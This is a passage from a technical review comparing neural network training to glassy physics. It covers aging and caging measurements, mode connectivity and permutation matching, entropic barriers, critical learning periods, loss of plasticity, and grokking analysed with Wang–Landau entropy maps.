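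Kerr Winter and Janssen adopted the hinge loss and looked for a wider range of glass properties. They trained about ten thousand fully connected networks, each with six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, using ten numbers that summarise each image. They repeated parts of the analysis on CIFAR-10, grouping its ten classes into two.

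They trained some of their networks with a regulariser, a penalty of (λ/2) Σ wᵢ² that pulls every weight towards zero. They found two transitions by varying λ and network size.

Without the penalty, the final loss fell from about 10⁻² to about 10⁻¹⁰ at roughly 0.18 weights per example, or 10,800 weights for 60,000 images. This drop is the jamming transition again. Even above that ratio, some starting weights led to a positive final loss. This is consistent with the curvature argument, which would rule out bad minima for these images only above 240,000 weights, far more than any of these networks has.

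The other transition depends on the penalty. When λ is above about 0.03, all the weights shrink to zero, the output is zero for every image, and the loss is 0.5. When λ is lower, different starting weights lead to different minima. Kerr Winter and Janssen showed this by training ten networks at λ = 0.01 and measuring the distances between them. The networks' final losses also differed, so they weren't just relabelled copies of one network, which can lie far apart in weight space but have the same loss. A positive λ also removes the flat regions at zero loss, because a network that fits every example can still reduce the penalty.

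This gives three phases to compare with a glass: underparameterised networks without a penalty, overparameterised networks without a penalty, and regularised networks with λ between zero and 0.03.

In each phase, Kerr Winter and Janssen first trained networks with stochastic gradient descent to bring them into a valley. They then switched to Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise of constant strength, equal in all directions. After a further waiting time, they measured the fraction of weights still within a small distance ε of their earlier values. The relaxation time is the time this fraction takes to fall to 90%.

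As a glass cools, its relaxation time rises very steeply and in theory becomes infinite at some temperature above zero. The networks' relaxation time rose only in inverse proportion to the temperature, as it would for freely diffusing weights. In the regularised and underparameterised phases it then levelled off, because the slope of the loss kept the weights moving even when the noise was negligible. In the overparameterised phase there was almost no slope, so the relaxation time kept growing as 1/T. Without noise, these networks practically stopped, but any noise set them moving again, so they weren't trapped behind barriers.

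| Sign of a glass | Underparameterised | Regularised | Overparameterised, near zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation time becomes infinite above zero temperature | No, it levels off | No, it levels off | No, it grows as 1/T |
| Caging | No | No | No |
| Aging | At low temperature | At low temperature, and more strongly | No |
| Uneven mobility | At low temperature | At low temperature | At low temperature on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 |

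Uneven mobility means that some weights move a lot while others barely move. In structural glasses, the mobile particles gather in particular regions of space. Weights have no obvious positions in space, and Kerr Winter and Janssen leave open whether the mobile ones are organised in some other way. They may be organised by depth. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* simulated a deep network built from spins, in which some layers relaxed too slowly for the simulation to measure. The network aged as its energy fell with the logarithm of time.

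 The network in that 2025 simulation consists of spins, however, so its layers may not correspond closely to those of an ordinary classifier.

Kerr Winter and Janssen suspect that caging is absent because the valleys in a network's loss have no typical size. Particles in a glass have cages of about the same width, so they hit the walls at about the same time, which produces a plateau in the displacement. A valley in weight space may be narrow in some directions and extremely long in others. The networks' displacement curves do contain a short plateau at low temperature. But it also appears at zero temperature, where there is no noise to help the weights escape from a cage, so Kerr Winter and Janssen attribute it to the shape of the loss landscape.

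### Power laws that don't need a glass

At long times, the fraction of weights still within ε of their earlier values settled at a level that depended on the temperature, T. In the regularised phase, this level fell as T^−0.48. A simplified version of mode-coupling theory, a standard theory of structural glasses, predicts an exponent of −0.5 for the corresponding quantity, so the two appear to agree closely.

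Kerr Winter and Janssen warn that the regulariser alone explains this result. If the loss consisted only of the penalty, each weight would sit in a bowl and spread out over a distance proportional to √T. The chance of finding it within a small fixed distance of any given point in the bowl would then fall as 1/√T. They calculated this chance for a bowl with the same λ and no disorder, and got values close to the measured ones.

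Kerr Winter and Janssen also found that, before levelling off, the fraction of weights within ε fell with time as t to the power −0.48 in all three phases. They count this as agreement with mode-coupling theory, which predicts −0.5 here too. But independent random walkers would give the same result. After time t they have spread over a distance proportional to √t, so the chance that one is still near its start falls as 1/√t. Diffusion can't be the whole explanation, because networks at very low temperature also seem to follow the curve, and they move mainly down the slope of the loss. Still, an exponent near −0.5 is poor evidence for a glass, because free diffusion predicts it as well.

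### Do overparameterised networks age?

The two studies appear to disagree about aging. Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw it in large networks, but Kerr Winter and Janssen report that overparameterised networks never age.

The two studies looked at different parts of training. Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured from the beginning and saw aging while the loss was falling. Kerr Winter and Janssen started after an initial round of training and a wait of at least 20,000 further steps, by which time their overparameterised networks had reached the flat bottom of the loss landscape. Baity-Jesi and colleagues found no aging at that stage either, once they had corrected for the changing noise. An overparameterised network therefore ages while its loss is falling and stops aging once it reaches the bottom.

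The two studies' results for underparameterised networks are harder to reconcile. Baity-Jesi and colleagues found that the displacement of a network with 10 hidden units resembled that of a caged glass, but Kerr Winter and Janssen saw no caging in any phase. Baity-Jesi and colleagues tested only one such network, at one batch size and one learning rate, and called the result only a possible sign of trapping. Kerr Winter and Janssen averaged over about 50 starting points, but used artificial noise and simplified images. They found a plateau without any noise, which suggests that the 10-unit network's curve might not indicate caging, though nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on that network.

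Whether training gets stuck depends heavily on the size of the network. An underparameterised network ages and ends at a positive loss, so comparing it to a glass is reasonable, though the match is incomplete. An overparameterised network can usually reach a loss near zero, and noise then keeps its weights moving. But displacement only measures how far the weights move. They could move around a flat region for a very long time without reaching a solution with different features, even if a low-loss path to one exists.

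### Transformers and language models

Both comparison studies used image classifiers, and the one with controlled noise used small ones. The longest waiting time in that study was only 7.5 times the shortest, which is enough to detect aging but not to determine how it continues over a long training run.

The closest measurement on a transformer comes from *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, which trained a single-layer transformer to compute (x² + y) mod 67. The researchers trained it for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data), split it into copies, and added tiny random disturbances to each copy from then on, tracking the correlation between the copies' weights. Copies made at the start drifted apart, stayed at a roughly constant correlation while the network memorised its training examples, and separated further around the time it started to generalise. Copies made after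 100 or 1,000 epochs remained almost identical for much longer. The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to about 0.01 within the first 100 epochs, and to about 0.0001 by epoch 10,000.

The researchers interpret this as aging, but their test compares copies with one another, whereas the other studies compare one network with its own past. Copies sliding into the same smooth valley would also stay close together, so a high correlation needn't mean that barriers confine them. The transformer was also trained with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero much as the regulariser does. Kerr Winter and Janssen saw the strongest aging in their regularised phase, so the transformer result fits with theirs even though the transformer can fit all its training data.

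A brief literature search found no measurement of aging or caging in a language model, although one may exist. The slow fall of a language model's loss can't substitute for such a measurement. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) describes a toy model of a language model's final layer, where the loss falls as a power of training time when the correct predictions are sharply peaked. The toy model's weights stay roughly proportional to the ideal ones and mainly grow in size, so its slow progress doesn't require a choice among many competing solutions.

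It also isn't clear which phase a language model belongs to. Its loss normally ends well above zero, because the next word of a text is rarely certain. By that standard it is underparameterised, like the small networks that age. But developers usually show a language model most of its training texts only once or a few times, so the examples keep changing and aren't quenched disorder in the way that 60,000 fixed images are. Anyone with saved copies of a model's weights from different points in training could measure the displacement directly, although they would also need the gradients of individual examples to correct for changes in the noise.

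## Are the low-loss solutions of real networks separate or connected?

To test whether two separately trained networks sit in separate valleys of the loss landscape, researchers look for a path between them along which the loss stays low. Measuring how fast the weights move can't show this. Before searching for a path, researchers have to account for a kind of separation that exists in every network, regardless of what the network learned.

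### Copies that differ only in their labels

Reordering a layer's units leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of 512 units gives every solution 512!, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶, equivalent copies. The counts for different layers multiply. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for three such layers and at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

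Someone inspecting a single network can ignore these copies because they all contain the same features, but the labels matter a great deal when two networks are compared.

The loss can be high halfway between two networks even if they differ only in the order of their units. Suppose a network's hidden layer has two ReLU units. The first receives x₁ and has an output weight of +1, and the second receives x₂ and has an output weight of −1, so the network computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Swapping the units doesn't change this function. But halfway along the straight line between the original and swapped weights, both units have input weights (½, ½) and an output weight of 0, so the network outputs zero for every input.

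### Curved paths

The straight line between two separately trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) measured the test error along such lines for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For VGG-16, an older type of convolutional network, the error rose to 90%, which is no better than guessing. For a Wide ResNet, it rose to 66%.

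They then let the route bend once. The two trained networks stay fixed as endpoints, and a movable point θ starts halfway between them. At each step, the algorithm picks a random position on the two-segment route through θ, computes the loss gradient there, and moves θ to lower the loss at that position. With this single bend, the training loss and test error were nearly constant along the whole route for a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. More than one such route can exist between the same two networks. Two searches between one pair of VGG-16 networks, which were 50 units apart, put the bend in places 29.6 units apart.

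Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found such paths independently, using a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate weight settings along the straight line and moved each one downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the settings couldn't all slide into the two valleys at the ends. Wherever the loss between neighbours was still too high, they inserted another setting. They trained ten networks of each architecture and recorded the highest training loss on the paths:

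| Network and data | Loss at the endpoints | Highest loss on the path | Test error, endpoints → worst point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% → 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% → 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% → 5.1% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% → 32.4% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 23.7% → 24.6% |

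An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so these barriers are low. They aren't always negligible, since the loss of ResNet-56 rises sevenfold on CIFAR-100. The figures are upper limits, because a better search might find a lower route. For the same reason, failing to find a low route doesn't prove that two solutions are separate.

Draxler and colleagues attribute the low barriers to spare capacity. For example, if the two-unit network above had a third unit with an output weight of 0, the two original units could swap roles without changing the output at any point. The third unit's input weights can change freely, so it first becomes a copy of the second unit. The output weight of −1 then moves gradually from the second unit to the third. The second unit can now become a copy of the first and take over its output weight of +1. Finally, the first unit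 becomes a copy of the third and takes over its −1, which leaves the third unit idle again. Without the spare unit, the network would have to pass through settings that give wrong answers.

In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found that multi-dimensional regions of low loss, not just single curves, connect many independently trained networks.

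Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended it to a diffusion model that generates pictures of flowers and to NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions. Their method moves a few layers of one network slightly towards the other, retrains to bring the loss back down, and repeats. The training loss stayed low for both models, but they tested only one pair of each, and some layers didn't quite reach the other network's weights. Low training loss also doesn't guarantee good performance on new data. When *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) used a similar method on ResNet18, the test loss rose along the path while the training loss stayed low.

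### Straight paths after matching the units

In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training leads to a single low-loss valley, if differences in the order of a network's units are ignored. They expected that, for most pairs of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the units of one could be reordered so that the straight line between the two networks' weights has no barrier. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two endpoints.

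Ainsworth and colleagues developed fast ways to look for such an ordering. One method scores every pair of units, one from each network, by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which is a standard problem with efficient algorithms. The weights into a layer can only be compared once the units in the layer before have been paired, so the method updates the pairing one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. It usually takes seconds to minutes, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best overall pairing.

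On MNIST, matching removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, it did so for ResNets much wider than the standard version, but not at standard width. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, it reduced the barrier by 67%. The remaining barriers are hard to interpret because there are 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ orderings, too many to check, and matching may have missed one that would remove them.

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering of neurons can connect by a straight low-loss path. So the single valley, where it exists, depends on which solutions training finds. Similarly, in the binary perceptron, the solutions that algorithms find are much better connected than typical ones.

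Two other papers give evidence that neuron labels cause much of the apparent separation. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes earlier experiments that fixed some of each neuron's weights in advance, so that neurons could no longer swap places. Straight low-loss paths connected separately trained networks of this kind without any matching. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a related result for a family of linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. The perfect solutions of these networks can form disconnected pieces, but reordering the hidden units is enough to move from one piece to another.

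The evidence for a single valley mostly concerns pairs of networks, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out. Even if we reorder the neurons in networks B and C so that each network has a straight low-loss path to A, there may still be a barrier between B and C. A single valley in the full sense would need one ordering of each network's neurons that works for all the other networks at once. The paper found that barriers among three networks fall as the networks get wider, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that such orderings exist.

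Transformers have more symmetries than reordering. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. One can rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weight matrices to compensate, after rewriting the normalisation steps in a suitable form, and the output stays the same. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, included these rotations in the matching. They trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and two six-layer versions of the language model GPT-2 on a collection of books, and measured the barrier in the test loss:

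| Matching method | Vision transformer | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| By activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| By weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, without rotations | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned versions adjust the matching to lower the loss of networks about halfway along the line, without changing what either endpoint computes. The barrier of 0.41 for GPT-2 means that, at the worst point, the probability given to the correct next token is typically about a third lower than at the endpoints. Without matching, it would be about 77 times lower. Theus and colleagues removed most, but not all, of the barrier for GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

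Because of the rotations, the individual coordinates of the residual stream can be arbitrary, so coordinate 17 in one transformer needn't correspond to any single coordinate in another. This is harmless when inspecting a network for directions, since a rotation moves a direction without destroying it.

### Flat directions

Reordering units produces separate copies of a solution, but some equivalent solutions form continuous curves. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is constant along the curve.

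Researchers often study flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, so an eigenvalue near zero means the loss is almost flat in the corresponding direction. An overparameterised network must have many such eigenvalues. If the loss is the squared error and the network fits every example exactly, each output on each example can contribute curvature along only one direction. A network with a million weights, trained on 50,000 images with ten outputs each, then has positive curvature in at most 500,000 directions, so at least 500,000 eigenvalues are exactly zero.

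But counting zero eigenvalues can give a misleading picture of how much room there is. Consider a loss with two weights,

L = (w₁w₂)²

which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The solutions form a cross made of the two axes. At the point (1, 0), the curvature is 0 along w₁ and 2 along w₂, as we would expect in a valley. At (0, 0), both eigenvalues are zero, which suggests that the loss is flat in every direction. In fact it rises along the diagonal, where w₁ = w₂ = t gives L = t⁴.

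Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, avoids this problem by measuring volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight space near a solution where the loss is less than ε above its minimum. When ε is small,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, m is a whole number and λ is the local learning coefficient. The smaller λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks as we demand a lower loss. An ordinary bowl with d weights has λ = d/2. For the cross, the area within the square from −1 to 1 is 4√ε(1 + ln(1/√ε)), so λ is ½ and m is 2 at the centre.

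| Loss | λ | Area with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Area with loss below 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 |
| Valley, w₂² | ½ | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
| Cross, (w₁w₂)² | ½, with m = 2 | 0.22 | 0.032 |

The logarithm of this volume is the entropy of solutions near that point. It can't be calculated directly for a large network, but noise can be used to estimate λ. Adding noise at a low temperature T to the weights around a solution raises the average loss by about λT. For a bowl, the rise is ½T per weight, a standard result in physics. One can therefore run noisy gradient descent close to the trained weights and divide the average rise in loss by T. The method needs only gradients, so it is also feasible for language models, although the estimate depends on the temperature and on how tightly the run is held near its starting point.

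As Yao and colleagues note, the theory gives a reason to expect extended regions of low loss but no algorithm for connecting two given networks. A low λ means that there is plenty of low-loss space around one solution, but that space may not reach another network's solution.

### Good solutions near a pretrained language model

Gan and Isola (*Neural Thickets*, ICML 2026) randomly sampled weight settings close to those of large language models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and added a small random number (standard deviation 0.005) to every weight. The fraction of altered models that did better than the original on a given task increased steadily with model size.

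The altered models were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 of them on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, and found that changes that helped with one task often hurt performance on others. This pattern was stronger in larger models. In a small experiment with networks that predict curves, nearby specialists appeared after training on many types of curve but not after training on one type, so they seem to depend on varied training data.

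Some of the improvements are superficial. Gan and Isola generated 3,000 altered copies of a model with 3 billion weights, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The vote was correct on 86.7% of the problems. The original model had found the right answer to 19.0% of all problems but written it in the wrong format, and had answered another 12.3% incorrectly.

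In the binary perceptron, by contrast, changing even a few weights of a typical solution usually means it is no longer a solution. However, Gan and Isola define a solution as a better score on one task, and the altered model may well be worse at predicting text in general, so their result doesn't show where pretraining loss is low. They also looked near only one trained model at a time, so their result can't show whether two separately trained language models are connected. It does show that models with very similar weights can be good at different tasks.

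### Does a low-loss path rule out a glass?

Whether a system is a glass depends on what it can reach in the available time. A search algorithm that knows both endpoints may find a path that training would practically never follow. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found evidence of this in Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They used the method of Draxler and colleagues to find paths with no barrier in the loss, then measured the curvature along them. The curvature rose sharply between the endpoints, so the low-loss region around each path was much narrower in the middle.

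A toy model shows why narrowness matters. Let y be the position along the valley and x the position across it, with the loss

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

The valley floor, at x = 0, is level. At temperature T, noise spreads x with a variance of T/g(y), so x has a narrower range where the curvature g is large. In the long run, the time the system spends near y is proportional to 1/√g(y). (The paper's formula amounts to 1/g(y), apparently because it is missing a factor of ½, but the argument is the same.) If the curvature is four times higher in the middle than at the ends, the system spends half as much time in the middle as at the ends. One such direction has little effect, but with 100 of them the factor is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the system almost never visits the middle.

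Physicists call this an entropic barrier. In the toy model, the factor doesn't depend on temperature, whereas the energy barriers of an ordinary glass become exponentially harder to cross as the glass cools.

To test the idea, Di Carlo and colleagues placed networks partway along a path and trained them further, moving them back onto the nearest point of the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, sometimes even though the loss increased on the way. They drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as one would expect if noise caused the drift.

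This is good evidence that training doesn't follow these particular paths, but weaker evidence that it stays in one valley, because networks that weren't moved back left the path in other directions. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their search methods may favour certain paths, so wider ones could exist. Entropic barriers would fit with the earlier finding that overparameterised networks keep diffusing after the loss has reached the bottom. The weights could move freely within a wide region and still almost never pass through the narrow part that leads to another region.

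A path also doesn't guarantee that the features stay the same. Suppose a network with one hidden layer uses only half of its units. We can set up the units of a different solution in the idle half, then gradually reduce the output weights of the first half while increasing those of the second. The network's output is always a weighted average of the two solutions' outputs. With squared error or cross-entropy, its loss is never higher than the same weighted average of their losses, so the network can move between two unrelated sets of features without crossing a loss barrier.

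The predictions of real networks do change along these paths. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network further along the path. Averaging helps only if the two networks make different mistakes. The error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along, and from four tenths onwards it was as low as when they averaged the two endpoints. Draxler and colleagues likewise found that, for their deeper architectures, two endpoints shared at most 70% of their misclassified test images.

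Straight low-loss paths may reveal more than curved ones about how networks reach their answers. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines two networks as similar in mechanism if the same changes to the input leave their outputs unaffected. By this definition, a classifier that ignores the background of a picture differs in mechanism from one that relies on it. The paper reports that two networks with no straight low-loss path between them use different mechanisms. This can hold only after accounting for symmetries, since a relabelled copy uses the same mechanism as the original. A curved path is much weaker evidence of similarity, because researchers have found one between almost every pair of networks they have checked thoroughly.

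These experiments compare networks by their predictions and their responses to altered inputs, which are only indirect evidence of the networks' features. Nobody seems to have followed individual features along a low-loss path, for example by checking whether a direction that represents wheels at one end still does so halfway along.

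## When does internal structure become fixed, and can it still change?

A low-loss path between two networks trained from different random weights usually has to be curved, unless their units are matched first. If two copies of one network are trained separately from a late enough step, a straight low-loss path often connects them without any matching. The earliest such step is roughly when training settles into one low-loss region.

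### Splitting a network partway through training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for k steps and made two copies of it. They trained both copies to the end, using a different random image order and different random distortions for each. They then measured the error at 30 points along a straight line between the two finished sets of weights. They called a network stable if the barrier in error was below two percentage points.

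At k = 0, the copies have the same random starting weights and differ only in the noise of training. Even so, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of guessing for every network except the smallest. Splitting later removed the barrier:

| Network | Data | Earliest split with no barrier | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | Start of training | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
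| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are based on error on test images. Measured by error on the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any of the splits tried.

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split, restarting the learning rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the pattern depends on the state of the network at the split rather than on the remaining training time.

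Early fixing like this doesn't require a glass. For example, a single weight w with loss (w² − 1)² has two valleys, at −1 and +1. If training starts at w = 0.01, a little noise determines which valley it ends in. Once w has reached 0.5, only a large push uphill could change the outcome. If two copies end in different valleys, their average is 0, where the loss is 1. Both the early fixing and the high loss at the average occur here without any frustration or disorder.

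Some of the early choices may also affect only the order of the units. Frankle and colleagues didn't reorder the units before interpolating between trained networks, so the times they report mark when noise stops affecting which valley a network reaches, even if the valleys differ only in unit order. ResNet-20 becomes stable with about 61,000 of its 63,000 training steps left, and its features could still change a good deal within one connected region.

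A second experiment suggests that the early training steps establish something useful. Frankle and colleagues trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values at a chosen training step and trained the sparse network again. When they reset ResNet-20 to its random starting weights, the sparse version ended 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. Sparse networks reached full accuracy only when they were stable in the branching test, and for the larger networks this required resetting the weights to an early training step instead of the start.

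### Early training on blurred images

In animals, poor vision early in life can cause damage that normal vision later doesn't repair. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in a convolutional network. They first trained it on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After a chosen number of epochs, they switched to sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images.

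Blurring the training images for 40 epochs at different points in training did the most harm around epoch 30, while the network was still learning quickly, and had little or no effect later. Training on upside-down images or on images with permuted labels did no lasting harm, and networks recovered from it quickly. Replacing the images with pure noise did less damage than blurring them, probably because a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail doesn't exist, whereas it learns nothing about images from noise.

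Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information of the weights to see what had changed inside the network. This quantity describes how strongly a small change in the weights alters the network's predictions. In normal training it rose sharply, then fell while accuracy continued to improve slowly. The network was most sensitive to blur when the Fisher information was high. A network trained on sharp images relied mostly on its middle layers. After 100 epochs of blurred images, it relied mostly on its upper layers instead, and still did after the images became sharp.

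This also resembles early fixing, because a division of labour between layers persists after its cause has gone. Achille and colleagues doubt that the blur simply pushes the network into a bad valley. They argue that the network would then either escape and recover fully or stay and do badly, whereas final accuracy declined smoothly as the blur lasted longer. This counts against a single bad valley, but a glass has many states of varying quality, so it could also produce a smooth decline. Achille and colleagues suggest instead that the network passes through narrow, highly curved regions early in training and can't easily return through them. These regions resemble the entropic barriers that Di Carlo and colleagues later described. The experiments provide no direct evidence for either explanation.

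Critical periods may also have a simpler explanation. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found them in networks without nonlinearities, where two pathways compete like the inputs from two eyes. The effect depended on the network's depth and the structure of the data.

A small example shows how competition can do this. Let the output be

f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

where the two "eyes" normally receive the same number x and the correct output is x. All four weights start at 0.01. With both eyes open, each pathway learns half of the task. If we cover the second eye by setting x₂ = 0, the first pathway learns everything and a₁b₁ reaches 1. When we uncover the second eye, the output is 1.0001x, so there is almost no error left to correct and the second pathway stays close to zero. No barrier holds it there. We could gradually lower a₁b₁ to ½ and raise a₂b₂ to ½ while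 keeping their sum at 1, and the loss would be zero all the way. Training has no reason to move along this path, so the early imbalance remains.

### Networks that stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on tasks that changed over time. With standard training methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning new things, until they did no better than a shallow network. This happened with many networks and training settings, both on tasks built from ImageNet and in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards.

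Loss of plasticity, in which a network learns less readily the longer it has been training, resembles aging in a glass, except that the network's data keep changing while a glass's couplings stay the same. It can also have causes unrelated to glasses. For example, a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer may end up with a negative summed input for every training example. Its output and gradient are then zero on every example, so its incoming weights stop changing. Heating a glass makes it mobile again, but a higher learning rate wouldn't help this unit, because there is no gradient or gradient noise to scale up.

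The branching test comes closest to showing when training settles into one valley, while critical periods and loss of plasticity show that earlier training can hinder later learning. None of these experiments followed individual features. In a language model, one could do so by learning a common set of feature directions from activations at several checkpoints. One could then record when each direction appears and whether its meaning changes afterwards. A feature that appears early and keeps its meaning while the weights continue to change would be a good example of structure that becomes fixed early.

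### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

In grokking, a network's internal structure changes long after the network has memorised its training examples, and it answers new examples correctly only after this change. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare memorising to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, and the later improvement to that glass slowly relaxing towards equilibrium.

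In one experiment, a one-layer transformer was trained on three formulas, each calculated modulo 67 (the remainder after division by 67). The training data covered half of the 67² = 4,489 possible pairs of x and y. The network grokked x + y fairly easily and x² + y after a longer delay. It memorised x³ + xy² + y but never learned to calculate it for pairs outside the training data.

To test the analogy, Zhang and colleagues estimated the entropy of solutions as a function of two quantities, the logarithm of the training loss and the test accuracy. In other words, they wanted to know how much of weight space has a given loss and a given accuracy. Picking random weights wouldn't work, because almost all of them have a high loss. They used a method from physics, Wang–Landau sampling, which works as follows:

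1. Divide the possible values of log loss and test accuracy into small rectangles, or bins, and set the estimated entropy of every bin to zero.
2. Let the weights move under a force that pushes them towards bins with lower estimated entropy. Random kicks and friction keep them moving at a steady temperature.
3. After every move, slightly raise the estimated entropy around the current bin.
4. Repeat this many millions of times. The size of the increase grows at first and then shrinks, so that the estimates can settle.

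Without the force, the weights would spend most of their time in the largest bins, because those contain most of the space. Each visit to a bin raises its estimate, which makes the weights less likely to return. The process reaches balance when the weights visit all bins equally often, and by then the estimates reflect the differences in volume. If one bin has 1,000 times the volume of another, its estimated entropy ends up higher by ln 1000, or about 6.9. The method gives only differences in entropy, not absolute values.

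Two adjustments make this possible for a network. Weight space is infinite, so Zhang and colleagues placed walls around the range of values that the weights reach in normal training. Test accuracy changes in jumps, which leaves it without a useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation based on how far the correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong answer. The calculation takes a lot of compute. The map for x + y took 60 million updates, at roughly 100 GPU-hours per million.

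### What the entropy map shows

For both formulas the network learned, ordinary training follows a roughly L-shaped path on the map. The training loss falls while test accuracy remains low, and then test accuracy rises while the loss stays small. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy along the second part of the path, so there was no sign that the network had to pass through a small region of weight space to get from memorising to generalising.

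They also compared the trained network with the most common kind of network at each level of training loss. At low loss, the most common kind answered new questions much better than a network that had only memorised its examples, especially for x² + y. A memorising network is thus in a rare state far from equilibrium, like a quenched glass. In the binary perceptron, by contrast, training finds solutions that do better on new patterns than typical ones do. High entropy doesn't guarantee good answers, since even the most common low-loss networks failed on new questions for the third formula.

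Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment on x + y with the weight norm (the length of the weight vector) fixed at 30, which is known to remove most of the grokking delay. The training path stayed only slightly below the highest-entropy states. They interpret this as slow cooling, in which a liquid remains near equilibrium and never becomes a glass. But fixing the norm also changes which weights are possible, and the strongly memorising states no longer appeared on the map. If the delay disappeared because the network had no such states to get stuck in, the result is little evidence about whether the original delay was glassy.

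### Could a barrier be hidden?

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) describes grokking as a first-order phase transition, which is an abrupt change between two distinct states, as when water boils. Zhang and colleagues say their map, which lacks the dip, overturns this theory because such a transition should involve a barrier and a sudden jump in test accuracy at equilibrium.

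Rubin and colleagues let networks reach equilibrium under noisy training and examined how that equilibrium changes with the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network, rather than how grokking unfolds over time. In one task, where the teacher adds a cubic term to a linear one, they calculated the probability distribution of each student hidden unit's overlap with the teacher's direction. Under some conditions, nearly all units have an overlap close to 0. Past a critical point, overlaps near +1 and −1 become equally favourable, and values in between are unlikely.

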